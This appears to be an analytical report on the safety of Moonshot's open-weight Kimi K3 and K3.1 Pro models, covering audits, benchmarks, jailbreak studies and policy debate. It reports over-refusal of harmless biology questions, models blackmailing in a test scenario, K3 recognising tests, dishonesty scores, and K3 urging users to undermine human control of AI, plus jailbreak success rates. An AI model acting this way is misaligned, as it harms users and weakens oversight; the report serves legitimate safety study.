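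Mindgard emailed Moonshot on 27 July, the day K3's weights went online, and wrote again a week later. It published its findings on 12 September. Moonshot contacted Mindgard only after the BBC asked Moonshot for comment that month, at least five weeks after the first email. Moonshot then told the BBC that it welcomed outside scrutiny and was talking to Mindgard, and it began an internal review. It told Mindgard by email that its models had shown a "high refusal rate" for such requests in internal tests.

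A slow reply to one firm could mean an email went to the wrong inbox. Still, a company that publishes weights needs a working way to receive warnings before release.

### What a high refusal rate can hide

Moonshot's reply does not contradict Mindgard. A developer can measure a refusal rate using undisguised harmful requests, and a model that refuses nearly all of them may still comply when a patient attacker disguises the same request. *RefusalBench*, a public leaderboard of how models respond to biology questions, supports Moonshot's claim about K2.6, though the result does not reflect well on the model.

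The benchmark has 47 prompts in each of three groups: harmless, borderline and dual-use. It sends each prompt five times. K2.6 refused 91% of the harmless prompts, 97% of the borderline ones and 95% of the dual-use ones. A further 75 trials use clearly dangerous prompts that every model ought to refuse. The main score, known as Youden's J, is the share of these dangerous prompts that a model refuses minus the share of harmless prompts that it refuses:

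Score = correct refusals − wrongful refusals

For K2.6 this is 1.00 − 0.91 = 0.09. A perfect model would score 1, and a model that refused everything would score 0. The table gives a few results. The shares of dangerous prompts refused are calculated from the other two columns.

| Model | Dangerous prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 100% | 3% | 0.97 |
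| GLM-5 | 73% | 0% | 0.73 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 77% | 0.23 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 91% | 0.09 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 9% | 0% | 0.09 |

Amazon's model has the same score as K2.6 for the opposite reason, which is that it refuses almost nothing. The two models differ greatly in how safe they are to release, but the score is a poor guide to this because it measures how well a model tells dangerous questions from safe ones.

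American models over-refuse too. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 77% of the harmless prompts and GPT-5.5 refused 58%, but K2.6 had the highest rate. Someone who runs a biology laboratory would find K2.6 close to useless and would have good reason to look for a copy with the refusals removed.

The leaderboard was posted on Hugging Face by an account named "appliedscientific", and it is unclear who runs it. Three AI models, from Nvidia, Cohere and AI21, judged whether K2.6 had refused. The results deserve less trust than those of an institute with a reputation to protect, although the difference between 91% and 3% is too large for ordinary grading errors to explain.

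### K3 with and without Moonshot's filter

Some of K2.6's refusals of harmless questions may not have come from the model. In August, Agarwal found a similar pattern with K3 on Moonshot's own service, which returned empty replies to 93% of harmless items from a biology knowledge test. The table compares K3 on that service, where it reasoned before answering, with K3's unfiltered weights at Together, where it did not.

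| Measure | Moonshot's service | Released weights at Together |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests refused | 70% | 4% |
| Unsafe requests refused | 98% | 86.5% |
| Blackmail in Anthropic's scenario | 4% | 22–26% |
| Honesty score on MASK (higher is better) | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| Attempts to persuade users to undermine human control of AI | 7% | 95% |

The filter explains most of the first row, since the empty replies show it at work. On the weights alone K3 told harmless requests from unsafe ones fairly well, but it let through more than one unsafe request in eight. (The audit's own list of runs gives different refusal figures from its main results, so anyone relying on them should check the logs.)

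The rest of the table is harder to explain. Agarwal plausibly attributes the drop in honesty to switching off the reasoning, since a filter that blocks questions would not obviously make the remaining answers more honest. However, the audit did not test the unfiltered weights with reasoning on, which would have separated the two effects. That test would also have been closer to how a serious user would run a downloaded K3, because reasoning makes the model more capable.

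K3's blackmail rates in both set-ups fell between those of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which blackmailed in no runs, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which did so in 98%. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, blackmailed in 13%. In two related scenarios, where the model could leak documents or let someone die, K3 did neither in any run.

K3 may have behaved well partly because it recognized the test. Agarwal read 100 of its reasoning records by hand, and in every one K3 explicitly stated that the scenario was a test. It used the researchers' term for the experiment, "agentic misalignment", in 42 of them and named Anthropic in 53. K3's training data probably included descriptions of the experiment, so the 4% result is a weak predictor of what it would do in a real office.

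K3 resisted a fixed set of jailbreaks about as well as GPT-4o and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and better than Claude Sonnet 4.6. Mindgard's successful attack on K3 Swarm is compatible with this result, since a person can adapt an attack to the model's answers.

K3 also correctly answered 88.9% of the questions on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to biological weapons. GPT-4o scored 85.0%. The audit's public files do not include K3's individual answers, so outsiders cannot recheck its score. Agarwal concluded that the main risks from K3 were the spread of such knowledge and later fine-tuning, more than the behaviour of the model as released. The audit did not include any fine-tuning, so the conclusion about fine-tuning rests on what is known about open weights in general.

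## What Moonshot discloses and prepares for, July to December 2026

Moonshot's launch post for K3 was mostly about benchmarks and features. Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *On Kimi K3*, a newsletter post published within days of the launch, that Moonshot's post "talks basically not at all about risks or mitigations". Moonshot also skipped the White House's voluntary 30-day review of new models.

Mowshowitz put the chance that people would regret K3's release at about 10%, and the chance that it was a rather serious mistake at about 2%. Mowshowitz thought the most likely result was a modest rise in ordinary trouble, and considered Anthropic's Mythos far more dangerous because it can put together a whole attack by itself and at scale, which K3 clearly could not. The government test, published a few days later, fits that judgement fairly well, since K3 completed only one in ten simulated network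 attacks.

The estimates are one person's guesses about one release, but small risks add up over many releases. If ten releases each carried an independent 2% chance of a serious mistake, the chance of at least one such mistake would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. The risk per release may also grow. Mowshowitz expected an open model to match Mythos by the end of 2026 unless the Chinese government intervened.

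Mowshowitz also worried about biological risks, because nobody was routinely testing open models for dangerous biological skills. K3 had beaten Claude Opus and GPT-5.5 on GeneBench-Pro, which tests judgement in computational biology. No earlier open model had come close. The test measures a research skill and provides little direct evidence about weapons. Mowshowitz passed on a user's report that K3 had no biology safeguards. In August, Agarwal's audit found a filter on Moonshot's service that blocked even harmless biology questions, so either the report was wrong or Moonshot added the filter after the launch.

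Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the White House and had since joined OpenAI, took a similar view in comments that Mowshowitz reprinted. He wrote that open models as capable as K3 probably make the world a bit more dangerous, but not enough for people to notice. He was surprised that China allowed the release. He attributed the decision mostly to Chinese officials not expecting AI to become very powerful, and partly to China's export strategy and shortage of chips. A company without enough chips to serve many customers gives up less by publishing its weights.

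Ball's employer sells closed models, but he had supported open models while in government. He still thought K3's level of risk might be acceptable, though he worried about later models.

### The case for open weights

Ball also warned that a world dominated by open models could end in "full AI communism", with the state providing AI as a public good. Bedor (2026) replied in *The Arguments Against Open Source AI are Very Bad*, "Freely available AI for anyone? The horror!" Bedor argues that the closed labs want to control access to AI so that they can charge for it. He adds that all proprietary software, including the labs' own models, already depends on open-source software that anyone may use.

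Other defenders argued that if attackers can download a model with a given skill, a closed model that withholds the skill mainly inconveniences people trying to stop attacks. Some users reported that K3 had done a defensive security task that Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol refused. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, concluded that American models should not refuse any task K3 can do. Mowshowitz replied that a filter that must catch every attack will always block some legitimate work.

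Sacks's argument is fairly strong for skills that K3 already has, but it is not a reason to release the next model, because a new skill isn't available to everyone until a model that has it is released. Bedor's comparison with ordinary software is similarly limited. It supports openness in general, but a developer still has to decide whether a particular model is too dangerous to publish.

### Published commitments

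A frontier safety framework would show how a developer makes that decision. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published one by December 2025. Most are American, but the list includes Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. Neither Moonshot nor any other Chinese developer is on it. The list predates K3, so Moonshot may have published a framework since.

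All twelve policies cover safeguards for deployed models, eleven cover protecting the weights from theft, and nine include a condition for halting deployment. Protection from theft means little for a company that plans to publish its weights. A condition for halting deployment would matter more for Moonshot, since it could stop a release before copies of the weights spread.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies on their conduct as well as their documents. The institute is an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. For the summer edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence gathered up to 3 June. The table gives the overall grades and the grades for three of the six categories.

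| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.AI | D- | F | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | D- | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | D- |
| Moonshot AI | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed |

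The index did not grade Moonshot, which is different from giving it a low grade. None of the three Chinese companies in the index had a published framework, so Moonshot would not stand out among them if it had none either. All three did badly, but the reviewers found Z.AI more transparent than its Chinese peers, and it was the only one of the three to answer the institute's survey.

A published framework does not guarantee a good grade either, since xAI has one and still failed overall. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous limits. But when a promise is public, outsiders can still notice if the company retreats from it.

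Some Chinese companies signed the international commitments agreed at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, under which developers promised to publish safety frameworks. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, written in 2025, found that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled these commitments and that compliance elsewhere was patchy.

Law could fill some of the gap. California requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Ball wondered whether California or the European Union would try to apply its rules to Moonshot. Mowshowitz expected that Moonshot would not comply and that neither jurisdiction would act for now.

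Concordia published *State of AI Safety in China (2026)* on 14 July, two days before K3's launch, so it came too early to cover Moonshot's disclosures about K3 or K3.1 Pro.

### How Beijing weighs open release

The Chinese government has more power over Moonshot than any foreign regulator, and its leaders want both open-source AI and control over it. President Xi Jinping told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference on 17 July, the day after K3's launch, to seize a "rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". In the same speech he called for laws, monitoring and emergency response systems to keep AI secure, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026).

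A contributor to Tech Policy Press who asked why Beijing tolerated the open release of K3 concluded that officials did not see it as an unacceptable risk. Open models have considerable benefits for China. They have put Chinese technology into workflows around the world, and they may make the people who build on it think better of China.

Official concern seems to have grown over the following weeks. Concordia's newsletter reported on 10 September that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the use of AI in biology as risks. Later that month it covered version 3.0 of a national AI safety governance framework. On 30 September it published an essay by Gabriel Wagner on how China weighs the risks and benefits of open weights, under the title *China is open-sourcing its best AI models. Is that safe?*

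These concerns need not lead to a ban. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute that follows Chinese policy, expects that Beijing may adopt "tiered governance", which would presumably put stricter rules on more dangerous models. When China introduced new AI export controls in the autumn, Wagner and Lindblad wrote that the controls were "not the end of open weight". Chinese developers would then need a way to publish strong models while limiting their most dangerous skills, as Moonshot tried to do with K3.1 Pro.

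### The hacking curbs in K3.1 Pro

Moonshot disclosed more about risk in its October launch post for K3.1 Pro than it had in the post for K3. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, described the post's section on hacking as frank and unusual for a model launch. Moonshot had removed hacking-related material from the training data and compared the released model with an unfiltered build of the same model. On an in-house test of writing exploits, the released model solved 81.0% of the tasks and the unfiltered build 90.5%.

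Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, reported this for Reuters as a cut in the model's "cyber-offensive capabilities". The size of the cut depends on which figure one looks at. The success rate fell by 9.5 points, which means that the model lost about a tenth of what the unfiltered build could do. The failure rate doubled:

Unfiltered build: 100 − 90.5 = 9.5% failed

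Released model: 100 − 81.0 = 19.0% failed

For an attacker, the first reading is closer to the truth, because a tool that works four times out of five is still very useful. Retrying might also make up for the loss. If failures were random and independent, two attempts at each task would succeed 1 − 0.19² = 96.4% of the time, which is higher than the unfiltered build's success rate with one attempt. Retrying won't help if the model always fails on the same hard tasks, and in that case the filtering has removed some of its capability.

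However, the test may have been too easy to show the full effect. An unfiltered build that solves nine tasks in ten has little room to do better, and the two builds might differ more on harder tasks. Running both on ExploitBench, where K3 scored only 32%, would show much more, but only Moonshot has the unfiltered build.

Filtering would also have a limited effect here, because Moonshot AI built K3.1 Pro by training K3 further. Filtering the data for that further training would keep K3.1 Pro from gaining more knowledge about hacking, but it would not by itself remove the knowledge already in K3, whose weights were public anyway.

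The same training also made K3.1 Pro better at programming, raising its score on Moonshot's own test of long coding tasks from 55.95% to 61.2%. Writing an exploit takes much the same understanding of code as finding and fixing a bug, so a model can get better at hacking without being trained on it. This may be why the filtered model still solved 81.0% of the exploit tasks.

Outsiders could check little of this. Maier pointed out that nobody outside the company could verify the launch figures until the weights came out. The exploit test remained unpublished even after that, so others could not repeat it. Moonshot did not say whether further training, the first thing a well-equipped attacker would try, would restore the missing skill. There is also no public threshold for judging the result. A score of 81.0% was evidently low enough for release, but outsiders do not know what score would have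 been too high.

BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* (2026) offers a partial outside check. The benchmark gives each model 100 practice targets, without source code, that have flaws in websites and programming interfaces. A target counts as solved only if the model proves all four stages of the attack. In results updated on 25 November, K3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol each solved 12, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 21, and Claude Opus 5 led with 22.

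DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is also open-weight, so attackers could already download a model at least as good as K3.1 Pro at this kind of work. With only 100 targets, DeepSeek's lead could partly be luck (the 95% intervals run from about 7% to 20% for K3.1 Pro and 14% to 30% for DeepSeek). BB Arena sells security exercises for training AI models. Its results cannot show that the curbs worked, because BB Arena had no unfiltered build for comparison and finding flaws in websites is a different skill from writing exploits.

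Wagner and Lindblad included the change in Concordia's brief of 29 October under the words "Kimi curbs cyber offense", which fairly describes its direction. Moonshot had measured a dangerous skill before release, tried to reduce it and published a figure that was not especially flattering. It had done none of this in K3's launch post.

### Refusals under attack

Removing a skill matters more if a model's refusals are easy to get around. FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, tested K3.1 Pro's refusals soon after the model's weights came out. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found that direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks succeeded 0.3% of the time, but that a simple attack on the safeguards raised this to as much as 99.4%.

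The first figure supports what Moonshot told Mindgard about its models' refusal rate, and the second supports Mindgard's warning. Neither measures whether the answers were good enough to help someone carry out an attack.

Kimi is not unusual among Chinese models in this respect. In May, FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) reported that low-skill attackers got past DeepSeek-V4-Pro's safeguards in 98% to 100% of attempts. One public jailbreak written for the previous DeepSeek model still worked unchanged, so DeepSeek had not fixed a known weakness.

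The American models varied far more. FAR.AI estimated in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, one that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. The cost for xAI's Grok 4.5 was $58 across all the subjects tested, and $24 for hacking alone. The cost for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was under $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000.

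None of those four was a Kimi model, and a success rate cannot be converted into a price. But the attack on K3.1 Pro succeeded 99.4% of the time, well above the three-quarters mark. Grok and Gemini were also cheap to break, so the results do not support a split between weak Chinese models and strong American ones.

FAR.AI argues that all the weaknesses on its leaderboard are fixable, because other developers already use defences against them. The argument applies less to Kimi, because its weights can be downloaded and some of those defences are filters and monitors that do not come with the weights.

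### The House report on Chinese open models

On 20 November, the Republican chairs of two committees of the US House of Representatives published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The Record covered it in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs found that companies choose these models because they cost little, work well and are easy to customise. They called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years.

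Their examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. Only Cursor's maker has a clear link to Moonshot. It has said that it built its coding model Composer 2 on Kimi, according to Fortune (2026). Airbnb's chief executive had named a different Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen.

For a company like Cursor, the risk depends partly on where the model runs. The China technology expert Samm Sacks argued in Semafor that what matters is who owns and operates the server, not who made the model. If Cursor runs its version of Kimi on American servers, its customers' code need not go to China, although any hidden trigger in the weights would remain.

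The chairs recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. In July, Ball had predicted a milder approach, in which the Trump administration would issue vague warnings that would scare regulated companies away. Either approach could reduce American dependence on Moonshot, but criminals could still download K3.1 Pro.

The chairs also want the United States to build up its own open models. Hedlin (2026) had made a similar case in September in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, arguing that the country should develop safer open-weight models rather than leave the field to China. An American model would ease the worry about Chinese control, but to be safer against misuse it would also need protections that still work after people download it. Its developer would face the same choice as Moonshot about which skills to leave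 out.
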